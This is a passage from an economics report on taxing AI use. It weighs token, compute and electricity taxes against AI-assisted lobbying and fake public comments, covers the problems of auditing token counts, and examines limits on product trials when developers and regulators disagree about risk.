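In both models, the tax falls on manipulation itself, which a tax office would struggle to identify. Recent proposals would tax things that are easier to count. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes taxes on data centres, chips, AI companies' revenue, and tokens, which are the short pieces of text that language models process and that companies use for billing. American politicians have proposed taxing tokens and the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

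Most of these proposals are about jobs, public revenue or electricity, not rent-seeking. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a bill that would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. But a tax on AI use would also raise the cost of writing a misleading submission, which raises the question of how much it would discourage rent-seeking.

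Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a detailed case for a token tax. The provider would add the tax to the customer's bill as a percentage of the price. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without their own AI companies could share in the revenue. To protect investment, the tax would apply only to final consumption, not to AI that businesses buy as an input.

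That exemption would probably cover most of the rent-seeking in this report, since a firm that uses AI to lobby is a business customer. Even if the tax applied, its effect would be small. Suppose each of the two firms competing for the licence spends 0.4 on staff and 0.1 on AI per unit of effort. A 10 per cent tax on the AI raises the unit cost from 0.5 to 0.51, and each firm cuts its effort from 50 units to 49.

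The tax would affect fake public comments even less. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens, a 300-token comment costs 0.3 cents and the tax adds 0.03 cents. That is negligible compared with the roughly 50 cents per comment that the broadband companies' campaign paid. A tax high enough to deter such a campaign would also make AI far more expensive for honest users.

A token count doesn't show what the text is for, so an honest explanation and a fabricated one of the same length would incur the same tax. Other measures have the same problem. Leahey (2026) points out that a bill from Senator Mark Kelly puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. That is enough for well over a thousand words of plain text but only a small part of a typical photograph.

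Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain why such substitutes are hard to avoid. A tax needs a base that officials can verify from records, and the harm from misinformation is spread so widely that it is difficult to trace to particular outputs. Electricity use is easy to meter, but it is even less closely tied to manipulation than token use is. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

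Counting tokens is also harder than it sounds. The same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens depending on the model or language. Irwin and colleagues warn that a provider could report fewer tokens to the tax office than it bills to customers, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to use. Some models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees, and an outside auditor would have to count those tokens too.

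Irwin and colleagues propose that the companies that rent out computing power should check the figures in up to three stages:

1. The computing company tries to verify the token count from its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, an auditor examines how the model produced its output.

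Nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would depend on the last stage. Companies are likely to object to that stage because it exposes their trade secrets.

A tax on computation would be easier to audit, but it would halve if a developer found a way to produce the same text with half the computation. Irwin and colleagues therefore prefer to tax tokens, or to combine the two taxes.

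People can also avoid a token tax by running a freely available model on their own computers. Faivre and Cen note that the tax misses both this use and the training of new models. As with hidden lobbying, the concealment premium limits how high the tax can usefully be set. If running a model privately costs 20 per cent more than buying untaxed tokens, anyone who wants to manipulate on a large scale will switch to a private model once the tax exceeds 20 per cent. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, though this would be less useful against models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

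A tax on AI use might do more good by funding checks than by discouraging use. In the simulation of fake content, detection was a much stronger deterrent than the tax. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes could fund oversight, and report that the American government's centre for testing AI received at most $10 million in the 2026 budget. But the revenue would fund inspectors only if the law reserved it for them.

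### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A government could also impose a Pigouvian tax on the companies that build AI, which works well if everyone agrees on the risk of harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies the case where the companies are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their expectations private.

Suppose a product would bring benefits of 100, all of which the developer can collect from its users. It may also cause 400 of harm to other people, for example by spreading false information. The regulator puts the chance of this harm at 50 per cent, so it expects a net loss of 100. The developer puts the chance at 10 per cent. If the tax equals whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay only 40 and releases the product.

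The fines in the simulation have the same weakness, because an agent that underestimates its chance of being caught also underestimates the expected fine. If the true chance is 20 per cent but agents believe it is 10 per cent, a fine of 2 deters them only as much as a tax of 0.2 would, and the tipping point is 0.3 instead of 0.1.

Charging the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects avoids this problem. The developer would owe 200 on release, so it would keep the product off the market. But regulators and developers can also learn about a product by trying it on a limited number of people, and a tax has drawbacks in that case.

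Suppose the chance that a trial reveals the risks is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, so that a trial on 4 per cent of people has a 20 per cent chance. Releasing the untested product to everyone for the trial period would cost society 100, and the regulator values learning the risks at 40. For a share s, the expected net benefit is

40√s − 100s

which is highest when s is 4 per cent. Now charge developers for the expected harm, so that they bear the full cost of 100. A developer that shares the regulator's view chooses 4 per cent. An optimistic developer thinks the trial is more likely to lead to a profitable release. If it values the information at 80, it chooses 16 per cent.

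The regulator could correct this with a higher tax on the optimist if it knew which developer was which. Doubling the cost of the trial to 200 for both would reduce the optimist's trial to 4 per cent, but also the other developer's to 1 per cent. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't help either, because the optimist would pretend to be worried to avoid the higher tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that limiting the size of the trial solves the problem. Without a tax, developers would ignore most of the harm to others, so both would want to test on more than 4 per cent of people. A 4 per cent limit therefore produces the right trial whatever they believe. The regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. The limit also works when a company couldn't afford to pay for all the damage it might do, whereas a tax on actual harm fails in that case even if everyone agrees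 about the risk.

This argument applies only to a tax at a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax with a sudden jump could have the same effect as the limit, for example by confiscating the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit. The result also relies on the regulator's own view of the risk as the right standard. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the limit will be too low and the public may lose a useful product.

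Approval can keep a dangerous tool off the market, but it does much less to stop people from using an approved writing tool to deceive. Permission to release a profitable product is also a valuable prize. Guerreiro and colleagues note the risk that dominant companies will shape regulation in their own favour, and some of the resources saved by controlling manipulation could go into lobbying for approval.
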